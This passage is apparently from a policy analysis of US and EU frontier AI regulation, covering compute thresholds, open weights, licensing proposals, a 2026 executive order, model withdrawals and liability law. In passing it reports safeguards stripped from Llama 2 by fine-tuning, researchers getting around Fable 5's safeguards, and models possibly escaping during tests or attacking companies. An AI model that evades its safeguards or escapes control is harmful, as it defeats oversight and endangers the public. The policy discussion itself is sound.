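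The European and American thresholds came from different ideas about whom to cover. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the European threshold covered the best models of 2023. The American threshold of 10^26, which first appeared in Biden's executive order, was meant for the next generation. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted it in laws that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, included the same threshold in a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act.

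Most of these American texts add a revenue test, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares.

| Law or draft | Training operations | Revenue test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, upper tier | more than 10^25 | none |
| California, New York and Illinois | more than 10^26 | more than $500 million a year for the heavier duties |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | more than 10^26 | more than $50 million for any duty, and $500 million for the heavier ones |

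Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 partly because a count of operations doesn't measure how a model is used. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in a high-risk setting, and that smaller, specialized ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses the 10^26 threshold. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish documents and report incidents, so a slightly misplaced threshold does less harm. In November 2026 the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced proposals for mandatory safety standards and oversight, which would make the choice of threshold matter more. Hashim and colleagues report that the proposals include emergency shutdowns.

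### Frontier models below the threshold

Counting operations works less well as developers learn to do more with fewer. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published in October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had used less pretraining computing than GPT-4.5. If OpenAI had continued to make each generation about a hundred times larger, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations and at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI did not have that many chips to spare, and its researchers had found more efficient ways to turn computing into performance.

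In December 2026, Anthropic's Kaplan disclosed in a reply to OpenAI that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Many used far less than that, according to IT之家. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) also reports the figure, which means that some of the world's most capable models fall below the threshold that three American states use to define frontier models. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

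This almost certainly doesn't exempt Anthropic from the state laws, because a single model is enough for those laws to cover a developer. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a model with more than 10^26 operations. If it also has more than $500 million in revenue, it must write and publish a safety framework. Kaplan said "most", so Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, as a reply to backslashN's post notes. In any case, Anthropic has treated the California law as applying to it.

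But the transparency report, which describes a particular model and the risks its developer has assessed, is required only for new frontier models. Anthropic could release a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, more capable than anything on the market a year earlier, without having to publish a report. It may publish one anyway, as it usually does. The European duties apply to each model separately, but their threshold is ten times lower, so they probably still cover many of the models that fall below the American threshold.

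The obvious fix is to lower the American threshold to 10^25 operations, but that has already met opposition. In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, attacked a bill that used this threshold and said Anthropic had written it. He warned that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30 he repeated the point and said that leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the cutoff, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

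Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens the case for that number, since most Claude models use less than a tenth of it, but it supports Sacks's wider argument. If Anthropic can build a leading model with less than 10^26 operations, companies with far less money can afford to train on the same scale, and any compute threshold low enough to cover Claude will cover them too.

Investors and start-up founders made the same complaint in November 2023, when they told Biden that his executive order would burden small companies. Stars and Stripes quoted Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz as saying that reporting to the government would by itself make new technology slower and more expensive to develop. Altman said at the time that regulation should apply to established companies working on powerful models and that governments should take care not to damage competition, which is roughly what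 a revenue test does.

Other fixes also have drawbacks. Perplexity, the measure OpenAI proposed, takes account of efficient training. For that reason, a METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* considered it a better guide than computing alone, though developers could game it. Legislators can also leave the definition to officials. The Great American AI Act would have the director of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI evaluation body, recommend changes every year, starting by January 2028. An annual review is slow for this industry, but quicker than waiting for Congress. California has a similar process, and Ziosi and colleagues list which companies the law should cover among the choices the state still has to make.

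### Four developers and three rules

The table shows which of four hypothetical organizations would have to comply with a rule on high-risk uses, a rule on the computing used in training, and a rule that combines computing and revenue. A large laboratory has trained a general chatbot with 2 × 10^26 operations and earns $10 billion a year. A newer laboratory has used $3 billion from investors to train a model with the same number of operations, and sells nothing. An open-weight developer with $2 billion in revenue has released a model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. A bank with $5 billion in revenue uses a small model, trained on its own records, to decide who gets a loan.

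| Organization | High-risk use | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | Only if it sells a tool for a listed use | Yes | Yes |
| Laboratory without revenue | No | Yes | No |
| Open-weight developer | No, but a business that hires with its model would | No | No |
| Bank | Yes | No | No |

The bank and the large laboratory are easy to cover, because a rule based on how AI is used applies to the bank and a rule based on computing power applies to the laboratory. Europe has both kinds of rule.

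The strangest result is for the laboratory without revenue, whose model is as powerful as the large laboratory's and no less likely to escape during a test or have its weights stolen. The case is realistic. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without a product on sale. California would still require such a company to report on each new frontier model it released and to report serious incidents, but not to write a safety framework. Under the Great American AI Act it would have no obligations, because it earns less than $50 million. A threshold based on spending would be more sensible than one based on income, because it would exempt start-ups that spend little on training and still cover laboratories that spend billions and can afford a compliance department.

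None of the three rules covers the open-weight developer. In Europe it would be in the upper tier, because 5 × 10^25 is above the threshold there. One of the most bitter arguments about coverage since 2023 has been over whether such a developer should be in that tier.

### Open-weight models

Meta was the main defender of open weights in 2023. Zuckerberg (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum*, gave Schumer's group four reasons for releasing models such as Llama 2:

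- Somebody would set the world's technical standard, and it was better for American companies to do so. The next leading open model, he noted, came from Abu Dhabi.
- Meta could build in safeguards, by choosing the training data, testing the model and working with cloud providers that would add filters.
- Open-source software is generally safer, because more people can find its faults and share the repairs.
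- Open models give people and businesses access to the technology and level the playing field.

Andrew Ng, who had helped found Google's AI lab, also worried about how Biden's order would affect open development. Stars and Stripes noted that companies were using open models to build tools without paying OpenAI or Google.

The case against starts from the fact that a developer cannot recall released weights. If OpenAI finds a dangerous flaw in a model on its own servers, it can change the model or switch it off. A developer that has released the weights can publish a better version, but the old one stays on other people's computers. In February 2023, Meta offered the first LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download. Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg that June to ask how Meta had weighed the risks.

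This weakens Zuckerberg's comparison with open-source software. When volunteers find a security hole in a web browser, users install the fix to protect themselves, but someone who wants a model's help with a crime has no reason to install one. Anyone who has the model's weights can also remove its built-in safeguards by training it further until it stops refusing requests. Tristan Harris, of the Center for Humane Technology, told the forum that his group had done this to Llama 2 for $800 and had then obtained instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that people could find such information online.

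That answer was a reasonable defence of Llama 2, because the test is how much a model adds to what a criminal could do without it, and in 2023 the answer was probably not much. It is a weaker defence of models that can carry out a cyberattack rather than just describe one. But the arguments about access and concentration of power have, if anything, become stronger. If only a few companies are allowed to run the best models, everyone else depends on those companies' prices and judgement.

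Zuckerberg said in 2023 that Meta was not zealous about openness and would reconsider if its systems came close to superintelligence. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source, and in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, without the weights. OpenAI moved the opposite way in August 2025, when it published two open-weight models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Amazon now has one too, called Ergo, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026). The dispute used to set Meta against OpenAI and Google, but each company now decides model by model whether to release the weights.

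The laws mostly treat open weights as a minor variation. Europe excuses developers of openly licensed models from some of the documentation, unless the model is in the upper tier, and California makes no exception for them. Neither deals directly with the fact that published weights can't be recalled, which would be a reason to make developers wait between finishing their tests and publishing the weights. Under the Great American AI Act, as the Future of Privacy Forum describes it, a developer could publish its report at the same time as the model. That is tolerable for a closed model, because anyone who spots a problem in the report can ask the company to withdraw the model, but thousands of people may have a copy of an open model before anyone has read its report.

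## Licensing and a new federal agency

Licensing forbids developing or releasing a model until a public authority gives permission, which it can later withdraw. This is stricter than requiring a developer to wait a month between finishing its tests and publishing a model's weights, because once the month is over the developer can publish the weights regardless of the test results. Licensing divided the companies more sharply than any other idea in 2023, and people on both sides often used the word for much weaker arrangements.

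### Registration, notification, approval and licences

Registration requires a developer to give an authority its name and some facts about its models. Notification requires it to report an event, such as the start of a large training run. Neither lets the government refuse permission. Biden's 2023 order required notification, and Anthropic had asked for something similar in its comment to the NTIA that June, so that officials would know about large training runs in advance. Altman blurred the difference between licensing and registration in his written testimony to the Senate, which suggested "licensing or registration requirements" as if the two were interchangeable.

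The government can license an AI company as a whole, as it charters banks, or approve each model separately, as it approves drugs. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for a National AI Charter Act would do both, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Congress would decide whether an AI company valued at $1 billion or more could do business, and a new federal authority would charter smaller ones. Charters would need reapproval every ten years, and high-risk systems would need separate federal approval before release.

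A government can also license auditors without licensing developers, much as states license accountants but not the businesses whose books they check. The FRONTIER Act, as Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July 2026, took this approach. WLRN reported that a new under secretary of commerce would license independent organizations to assess AI companies' practices. The bill also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power differs from a licensing requirement because a developer may go ahead until the secretary uses it.

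### The steps of a licence

OpenAI's comment to the NTIA and Microsoft's *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, both from spring 2023, outline a licensing system. Neither company drafted a law, but the steps are fairly clear.

1. **Application.** The developer describes the model it plans to train, the computing it will use and how it will protect the weights. Microsoft wanted the regulator to hear about large training runs before they began. If release needs separate permission, the developer applies again once the model exists.
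2. **Evidence.** The developer hands over its risk assessments and the results of tests by its own staff and by outsiders.
3. **Decision.** The agency grants the licence, refuses it or asks for more evidence.
4. **Conditions.** The agency may allow release only to certain customers, or only with monitoring and incident reports. Microsoft would have confined the most capable models to data centres that had licences of their own, so that a second company could cut off a model that went wrong.
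5. **Withdrawal.** The agency takes the licence back if the developer breaks a condition or somebody discovers a new danger.

The effect of the third step depends on what happens if the agency does nothing. A drug stays off the market until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, so the company bears the cost of delay. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a framework with the opposite default. CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release, but it could not block one, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so an overworked agency would not hold up releases. A bill from Representative Josh Gottheimer would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review each new version of the most powerful models in 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman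 wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

Khawam (2026) pointed out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them. Withdrawing a licence after that does little, so the agency has to make the right decision before the weights are published.

A licensing law must also define when a changed model counts as a new one. If every update needs a new application, developers will delay fixes. But if updates never need one, a licensed chatbot may later gain internet access and the ability to run code without the agency reviewing the change.

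### Who wanted an agency and who wanted licences in 2023

In 2023, the same people often supported both a new agency and licences, but either can exist without the other. An existing agency can issue licences, as the Commerce Department already does for exports, and a new agency can study and advise without issuing any.

OpenAI wanted both licensing and a new federal agency. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses in May what rules they would write, Altman proposed an agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also proposed safety standards and independent audits. In its comment to the NTIA a month later, OpenAI applied the idea to future generations of the most capable models and compared it with licensing in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Marcus also told the senators that he wanted an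 agency, which could review systems before their release and recall them afterwards.

Microsoft went furthest in one respect by calling for a new regulator to license both highly capable models and the data centres that run them. Its blueprint, published nine days after Altman testified, relied on existing laws and agencies for ordinary applications. On September 12, Microsoft's Brad Smith told Blumenthal and Hawley that their framework was a strong and positive step, and he endorsed its independent oversight body and its licences for advanced models and high-risk uses.

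IBM wanted neither licensing nor a new agency. Its witness, Montgomery, told Senator Lindsey Graham that Congress should build on existing agencies. When Graham asked whether a company should need a licence to produce AI tools, she conceded that some tools might require one. In September IBM's chief executive, Krishna, opposed licensing without making that exception. He argued that it would raise costs, hold back open-source developers and smaller companies, and strengthen the few firms that already lead the industry.

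Google opposed a new agency more than it opposed licensing. In its comment to the NTIA, it proposed a hub-and-spoke model, in which existing agencies regulate AI in their own fields with technical guidance from a central body such as NIST. It rejected a "Department of AI", arguing that bank regulators understand lending, and health regulators understand medicine, better than a new agency would. But Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said in an interview at the time that he was not opposed to new licensing requirements, so long as the government looked at the technology as a whole.

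Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, who testified alongside Smith on September 12, could accept enhanced licensing of AI services in high-risk sectors. This was yet another meaning of licensing, since it would regulate uses of AI. He called uncontrollable artificial general intelligence science fiction and warned that other countries would build AI with or without American parts.

Smaller developers mostly disliked licensing. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, compared a licence to train models with a licence to write code. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that licensing would fail in practice because the cost of training a given model keeps falling, and that it would leave society dependent on a few models with the same weaknesses. Other researchers were more open to it. The policy paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, whose contributors included employees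 of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, discussed licences as one way to enforce safety standards, but warned that they could lead to regulatory capture and reduce innovation.

So there was more support for some kind of licence than for any particular one. Altman's own support did not last, and in May 2025 he told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

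### The argument for licensing

The case for a licence, rather than a fine or a lawsuit after the harm, rests on five premises:

1. Some models could cause severe harm.
2. The harm may be impossible to undo.
3. Tests can detect the danger beforehand.
4. An agency could judge the tests.
5. The harm prevented is worth more than the delay.

In 2023, most of the doubts were about whether AI could cause severe harm. Dally was right that nobody had seen an uncontrollable AI, and in the tests that provided the best evidence available, models mostly did nothing alarming. But a model could cause severe harm without being uncontrollable, for example by breaking into hospital computers, and OpenAI's agents attacked real companies in 2026. A critic can still say that licensing burdens every model above a threshold because of a few bad ones, though that is true of licensing in general, including for pilots.

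If the harm were easy to undo, letting companies release what they like and shutting down the failures would be less burdensome than licensing. The AI Kill Switch Act from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran roughly follows this plan. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) described how companies would report incidents within 15 days and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could then order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. That may well be enough for a chatbot on its developer's servers, but nobody can recall open weights, and a shutdown doesn't return stolen medical records. Harm can also begin before release, as it did in the Hugging Face attack. The Act doesn't cover structured tests or systems that a company has not offered to others, and a licence to release wouldn't have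 covered the attack either. The difficulty of undoing harm therefore supports licences for publishing weights, and for training or internally using the most dangerous models, better than it supports licences for selling ordinary chatbots.

Testing is the weakest part of a licensing system. Tests can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but they may miss one if the testers ask the wrong questions. The problem may be growing. Nat Purser, of a research institute that favours compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee, and that it is getting harder to understand why they do what they do. Defenders of licensing can fairly reply that imperfect tests still catch some dangers, and that the agency can withdraw a licence when somebody finds another. But this defence relies partly on withdrawing licences, and a shutdown power would serve that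 purpose almost as well.

Even if the tests are good, the agency needs people who can interpret the results. Blumenthal, who wanted an agency, warned at the May hearing that without money and scientific expertise it would be no match for the companies. Kennedy asked Altman whether he would take the job of running it, and Altman said he loved his current one. The exchange was partly a joke, but the agency would have to hire from the same small group of people that the laboratories pay so well. The Institute for Security and Technology made a similar point about CAISI, saying it would need the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Congress can solve part of this problem by charging the companies fees, raising salaries and licensing outside testers. Outside testers would reduce the workload, but the government would still need people who can tell whether the testing was done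 properly.

The last premise is a matter of arithmetic, at least in principle. Let *p* be the chance that a model would cause a catastrophe without a review, *q* the chance that the review would prevent it, *H* the damage and *C* the cost of the review and the delay. The review is worth having if

*p* × *q* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the damage would be $1 trillion, that the review would prevent it half the time, and that the review costs $1 billion in all. The review then breaks even if one model in 500 is catastrophic. The benefit is ten times the cost if the figure is one in 50, and a tenth of the cost if it is one in 5,000. People who agree about everything else can differ that much about *p*. Supporters of licensing also tend to forget that *q* should count only the dangers that the company's own tests would have missed.

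Part of *C* falls on new firms. A large company can keep a department for applications and earn money from its old models while it waits, but a start-up may run out of cash. Krishna and Delangue raised this objection, which is also the basis of the theory that licensing suits large companies. A high threshold answers most of the objection, because a firm that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to apply. This reasoning becomes weaker as frontier models become cheaper to train.

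Foreign developers are harder to regulate. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on American releases could hand Chinese rivals a victory. A licensing law can apply to foreign models sold in the United States, just as foreign drug companies need FDA approval to sell there. But it can't stop a company in Hangzhou from publishing weights for the rest of the world, or an American from downloading them. There is still a case for licensing the most advanced models, since a review of a month or two matters less if the American lead is longer than that. But foreign competition limits how long a review can take, and it makes permanent refusals hard to sustain without an agreement between countries.

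Together, the premises make a decent case for licensing a small number of models, with short deadlines and special attention to open weights and to use inside the laboratories. They don't support licensing general-purpose AI as a whole.

### The order of June 2026 and the withdrawn models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, and the White House began work on an executive order. President Trump at first refused to sign a draft that he considered too regulatory. According to a comment in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, the version he signed on June 2 was nearly identical, except that the review before release was 30 days instead of 90.

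Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyberattacks and a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government. As part of the classified process, the NSA's director would decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they released it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with the government. The order also stated that nothing in the section containing these instructions authorized a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models.

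Ten days after Trump signed, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

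The order followed reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to do cybersecurity work it should have refused. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could do the same work and that defenders did it routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. An anonymous White House official told Politico that export controls had been a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us". The public never saw the evidence, so outsiders have little basis for judging between the two accounts.

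Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1, after nineteen days. In the letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 only to approved American organizations. These terms look much like licence conditions, but the two sides negotiated them in private and they applied to only one company.

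OpenAI received a request rather than an order, and on June 26 it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that he had planned an open launch. RANE reported that the company also said it didn't think such a process should become the long-term default. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites a July 8 Axios report that the administration had approved a broad launch. The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether a developer in the program could share a model with foreign governments.

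Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, calls the result a licensing system in all but name. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) did the same in June, and its author had predicted such a system when Trump signed the order. By the strict definition, they are only partly right about Anthropic and closer to right about OpenAI. Nobody had forbidden Anthropic to release Fable 5, so Commerce was using a shutdown power when it acted on June 12. OpenAI, by contrast, held back a finished model until officials agreed to its release. No rule required this, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

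Conner also calls the withdrawals a stark contradiction of the June 2 order. They probably didn't contradict it legally, because the licensing clause limited only its own section of the order, and Commerce acted under its separate authority over exports. But the clause was a poor guide to what the government would do, since a company that read it on June 2 would reasonably have concluded that it could release a model without asking permission.

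### Discretion and written rules

Officials with broad discretion can act within hours and without revealing to an attacker what they have found, which Congress can't do. Even the Center for American Progress, which harshly criticized the administration, accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* acknowledged that Anthropic too had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it called the new system arbitrary and the worst version of licensing.

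When officials have discretion, outsiders can't tell a good decision from a bad one. The Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic over military uses of its models for months before the withdrawal. Commerce officials may have been worried only about hacking, but the order could have looked the same if they had wanted to punish a company that had annoyed the president. Conner gives another example, in which an administration secretly accepts the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner with early access to new models and rejects the Democratic National Committee before an election.

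Discretion also makes it hard for willing companies to comply, because a developer can't find out on its own whether a model will need a review if the threshold is secret. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the uncertainty that such case-by-case interventions were creating. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that by the end of June some people in the industry were longing for Biden-style regulation. In his order, Biden had mainly asked developers of the largest models for reports.

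Model reviews could be less secretive without harming security. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepted the case for reviewing models before release, but wanted published thresholds, fixed timelines, clear outcomes and somebody accountable for them. She pointed to American export rules for encryption, which for decades publicly stated the key length, in bits, above which a product faced controls, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could likewise publish a rough threshold based on computing power or abilities, so that developers know when a review applies, and keep the hacking tests secret.

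Export controls show that a statute can still leave officials with discretion. They have been law for decades, but Congress exempted them from most of the usual requirements for public notice and court review. The Atlantic Council adds that they fit a public AI service badly because they normally restrict a defined use, such as building a weapon, rather than a whole class of people's access to an entire service. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes the June order as a continuation of the administration's habit of governing through broad executive discretion. A new licensing law could easily give officials the same discretion if it let them refuse any model they thought unsafe without explaining why.

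The details that matter are therefore procedural. Officials would have to give written reasons, a court would have to be able to overrule them, and a temporary ban would have to expire unless they justified it again. Conner proposes mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override for any restriction on a model. The Constitution may require some of this anyway. It is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argued that any law that licenses them should include First Amendment protections. In 1965, the Supreme Court ruled that state film censors had to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and get a prompt ruling from a judge. An AI agency with that burden would have to show that a model was dangerous, whereas drug companies have to show that their drugs are safe.

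### The MONITOR Act and the choice of agency

Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. In his news release, carried by the Targeted News Service, he promised "much-needed oversight" of the most advanced AI development. According to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, he had argued at a conference in October, much as Schumer did in 2023, that competition would undermine voluntary promises.

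Under his bill, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a full licensing regime and, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does. The bill is closer to Altman's 2023 proposal than to anything OpenAI asks for now. Independent verification organizations would do the testing, which would ease the government's shortage of experts.

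The rival bills put the power to stop a model in different places.

| Proposal | Federal body in charge | Permission before release? | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in Commerce | Yes, for each advanced model | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | New regulator in Commerce | No general licence, but models must meet federal standards | Yes, including emergency orders |
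| FRONTIER Act (revised) | New regulator in Commerce | No | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | DHS | No | Yes, after an incident |
| National AI Charter Act (framework) | New charter authority, and Congress for the largest companies | Yes, for the company and for high-risk systems | Yes |

The first two rows are more alike than they look. If the commerce secretary can block any model that fails a federal standard, a sensible developer will ask for the secretary's view before spending money on a launch. The main difference is that when the government is slow, a developer has to wait under an approval rule but can go ahead under a blocking power.

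The debate has shifted from whether a single agency should oversee AI to which agency should do it. Senator Sanders wants a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, and wants companies to suspend advanced development until the department sets safety requirements, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Gottheimer prefers the NSA, which employs people who understand hacking but has little experience regulating companies in public. If Congress passed several of these bills, a developer could receive both approval from Commerce and a shutdown order from Homeland Security.

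Google's objection to a Department of AI still holds for lending and medicine, where existing regulators know those industries. No existing regulator specializes in hacking by unreleased models or in AI that builds its own successor. The three leading bills would assign those risks to the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, the agency Google suggested in 2023 as a hub to advise other agencies. Google wanted NIST to issue guidance, whereas each bill would let a new regulator within the department block a model.

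## Liability for harm caused by AI

A regulator that can block a model acts before anyone is hurt, whereas courts mostly apply liability law afterwards, to decide who pays for the harm. But a company that expects to pay has a reason to be careful beforehand. In 2023 Senator Hawley hoped that lawsuits could do much of what other senators wanted a new agency to do.

### Who pays when a model causes harm

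Suppose a software company uses a frontier model to build an assistant that advises hospitals on drug doses. A doctor follows its advice, and the patient suffers an injury that costs $1 million. The patient could blame the developer that trained the model, the doctor who used the assistant, or the deployer, which is the lawyers' term for the software company or hospital that put the assistant into service. If they don't pay the full cost, the patient bears the rest.

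According to *Panel* (Keith, 2026), which reports a discussion among legal and technology experts, a negligence claim generally has four elements: the defendant owed a duty of care, it failed to take reasonable precautions, the claimant suffered an injury that the law recognizes, and the failure caused the injury. To prove that a developer failed to take reasonable precautions, a patient injured by a model's advice on doses would need to know how the developer had tested that advice, and most of that evidence is in the developer's files. Under strict liability, the patient would only have to prove that the model caused the injury.

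American product liability lies between the two. A manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product even if it was careful, but the claimant has to prove the defect, often by showing that a safer design was feasible. Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide.

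The table shows who bears the patient's $1 million if the only possible defendant is the developer.

| Rule | Developer took reasonable care | Developer was careless |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Patient | Developer |
| Strict liability | Developer | Developer |
| Safe harbor for publishing a safety report | Patient, if the developer published one | Patient, if the developer published one |

A private right to sue lets the patient start the case. If a statute gives that power only to an attorney general, the patient depends on the attorney general to bring a case under it.

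Contracts can shift the cost again. One of the largest AI providers now makes its business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would stop developers from unreasonably limiting their liability by contract. It would also make a deployer liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. A hospital using a free model from a foreign laboratory could then owe all the damages the laboratory would have owed.

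### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Under Section 230, nobody may treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Senator Graham explained the idea at the May 2023 hearing by comparing a social media company to the owner of a billboard. If someone puts a slander on the billboard, the victim can sue that person but not the owner.

The protection does not cover content that the service itself helped to create. The statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it. The case against protecting chatbots is that they generate content rather than reproduce it, a distinction Marcus drew for Graham. The chatbot that falsely accused a law professor, for example, was not repeating anyone else's accusation. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar during a Supreme Court argument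 in February 2023, and Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said that they did not mean it to cover such text.

The argument for applying Section 230 to chatbots is that their output is based on other people's material, since the user supplies the request and the facts often come from web pages. Courts have protected search engines that show extracts from such pages, and a chatbot that accurately quotes a defamatory article does something similar. A summary is harder to classify because the model generates the wording but someone else made the claim. Section 230 probably does not cover an invented accusation and may well cover a quotation, but courts will have to decide many cases in between.

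Hawley and Blumenthal tried to remove the doubt in June 2023 with a short bill that would have denied Section 230 protection to generative AI. When Hawley asked the Senate to pass it without a vote that December, a single objection, from the Republican Ted Cruz, blocked it. Later proposals went further. The AI LEAD Act would define AI systems as products, which would rule out the Section 230 defence, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. A draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would repeal Section 230 after two years, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

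Even if AI companies could not use Section 230 as a defence, plaintiffs would still have to prove their claims. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia after ChatGPT invented an embezzlement accusation against him. OpenAI won in May 2025 without needing Section 230, partly because Walters had not shown that the company was negligent.

### Lawsuits or existing law in 2023

Blumenthal said at the May hearing that AI companies and their clients should be liable for the harm they cause, and that liability could be "the most powerful tool of all". Hawley distrusted agencies, which he said usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked, according to the transcript that Hendrix published. He wanted a federal right to sue, alone or in a class action, for anyone harmed by generative AI, including people given false medical or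 election information.

Altman was much vaguer about liability than about licensing. He told Durbin that he did not yet know the right answer, and that responsibility was shared by companies like his, users and the businesses that build on a model. When Graham asked whether a person harmed by ChatGPT could sue OpenAI, Altman first said the question was beyond his expertise, then said companies should have clear responsibility. He agreed that OpenAI was not claiming Section 230 protection. He replied to Hawley by asking whether people couldn't already sue, but added that clearer laws would be good.

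Montgomery said IBM wanted a standard of reasonable care, as in negligence law. She pointed out that a company that discriminates in lending or hiring is already responsible, whether or not it used an AI tool. This was consistent with IBM's wish to regulate uses of AI. It also meant that the bank or employer, rather than the developer, would usually be sued first.

Both executives were fairly comfortable with existing law. It protects a careful company and leaves the claimant to find out what went wrong inside a system that even its makers don't fully understand. Marcus thought the law had gaps, but he doubted that Hawley's plan would fill them, because a lawsuit can take a decade. Hawley asked whether lawsuits were slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways they were. So far the comparison favors Hawley. The Florida mother sued Character.AI in October 2024 and settled in January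 2026, while Congress has still not passed a law on AI liability.

### A trillion-dollar accident at a ten-billion-dollar firm

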